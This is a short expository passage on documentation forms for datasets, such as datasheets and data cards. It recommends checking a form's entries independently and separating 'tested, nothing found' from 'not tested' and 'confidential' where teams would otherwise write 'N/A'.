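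A completed form can create false confidence, even when nobody has lied. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. Someone other than the creator should therefore check a sample of the form's entries, for example by running the topic classifier again or asking the model named in the form to reproduce part of the data. The form should also separate "tested, nothing found" from "not tested" and "confidential". Participants in the research behind data cards wanted to know why information was missing, but teams wrote "N/A" when they were unsure, which could have meant any of the three.
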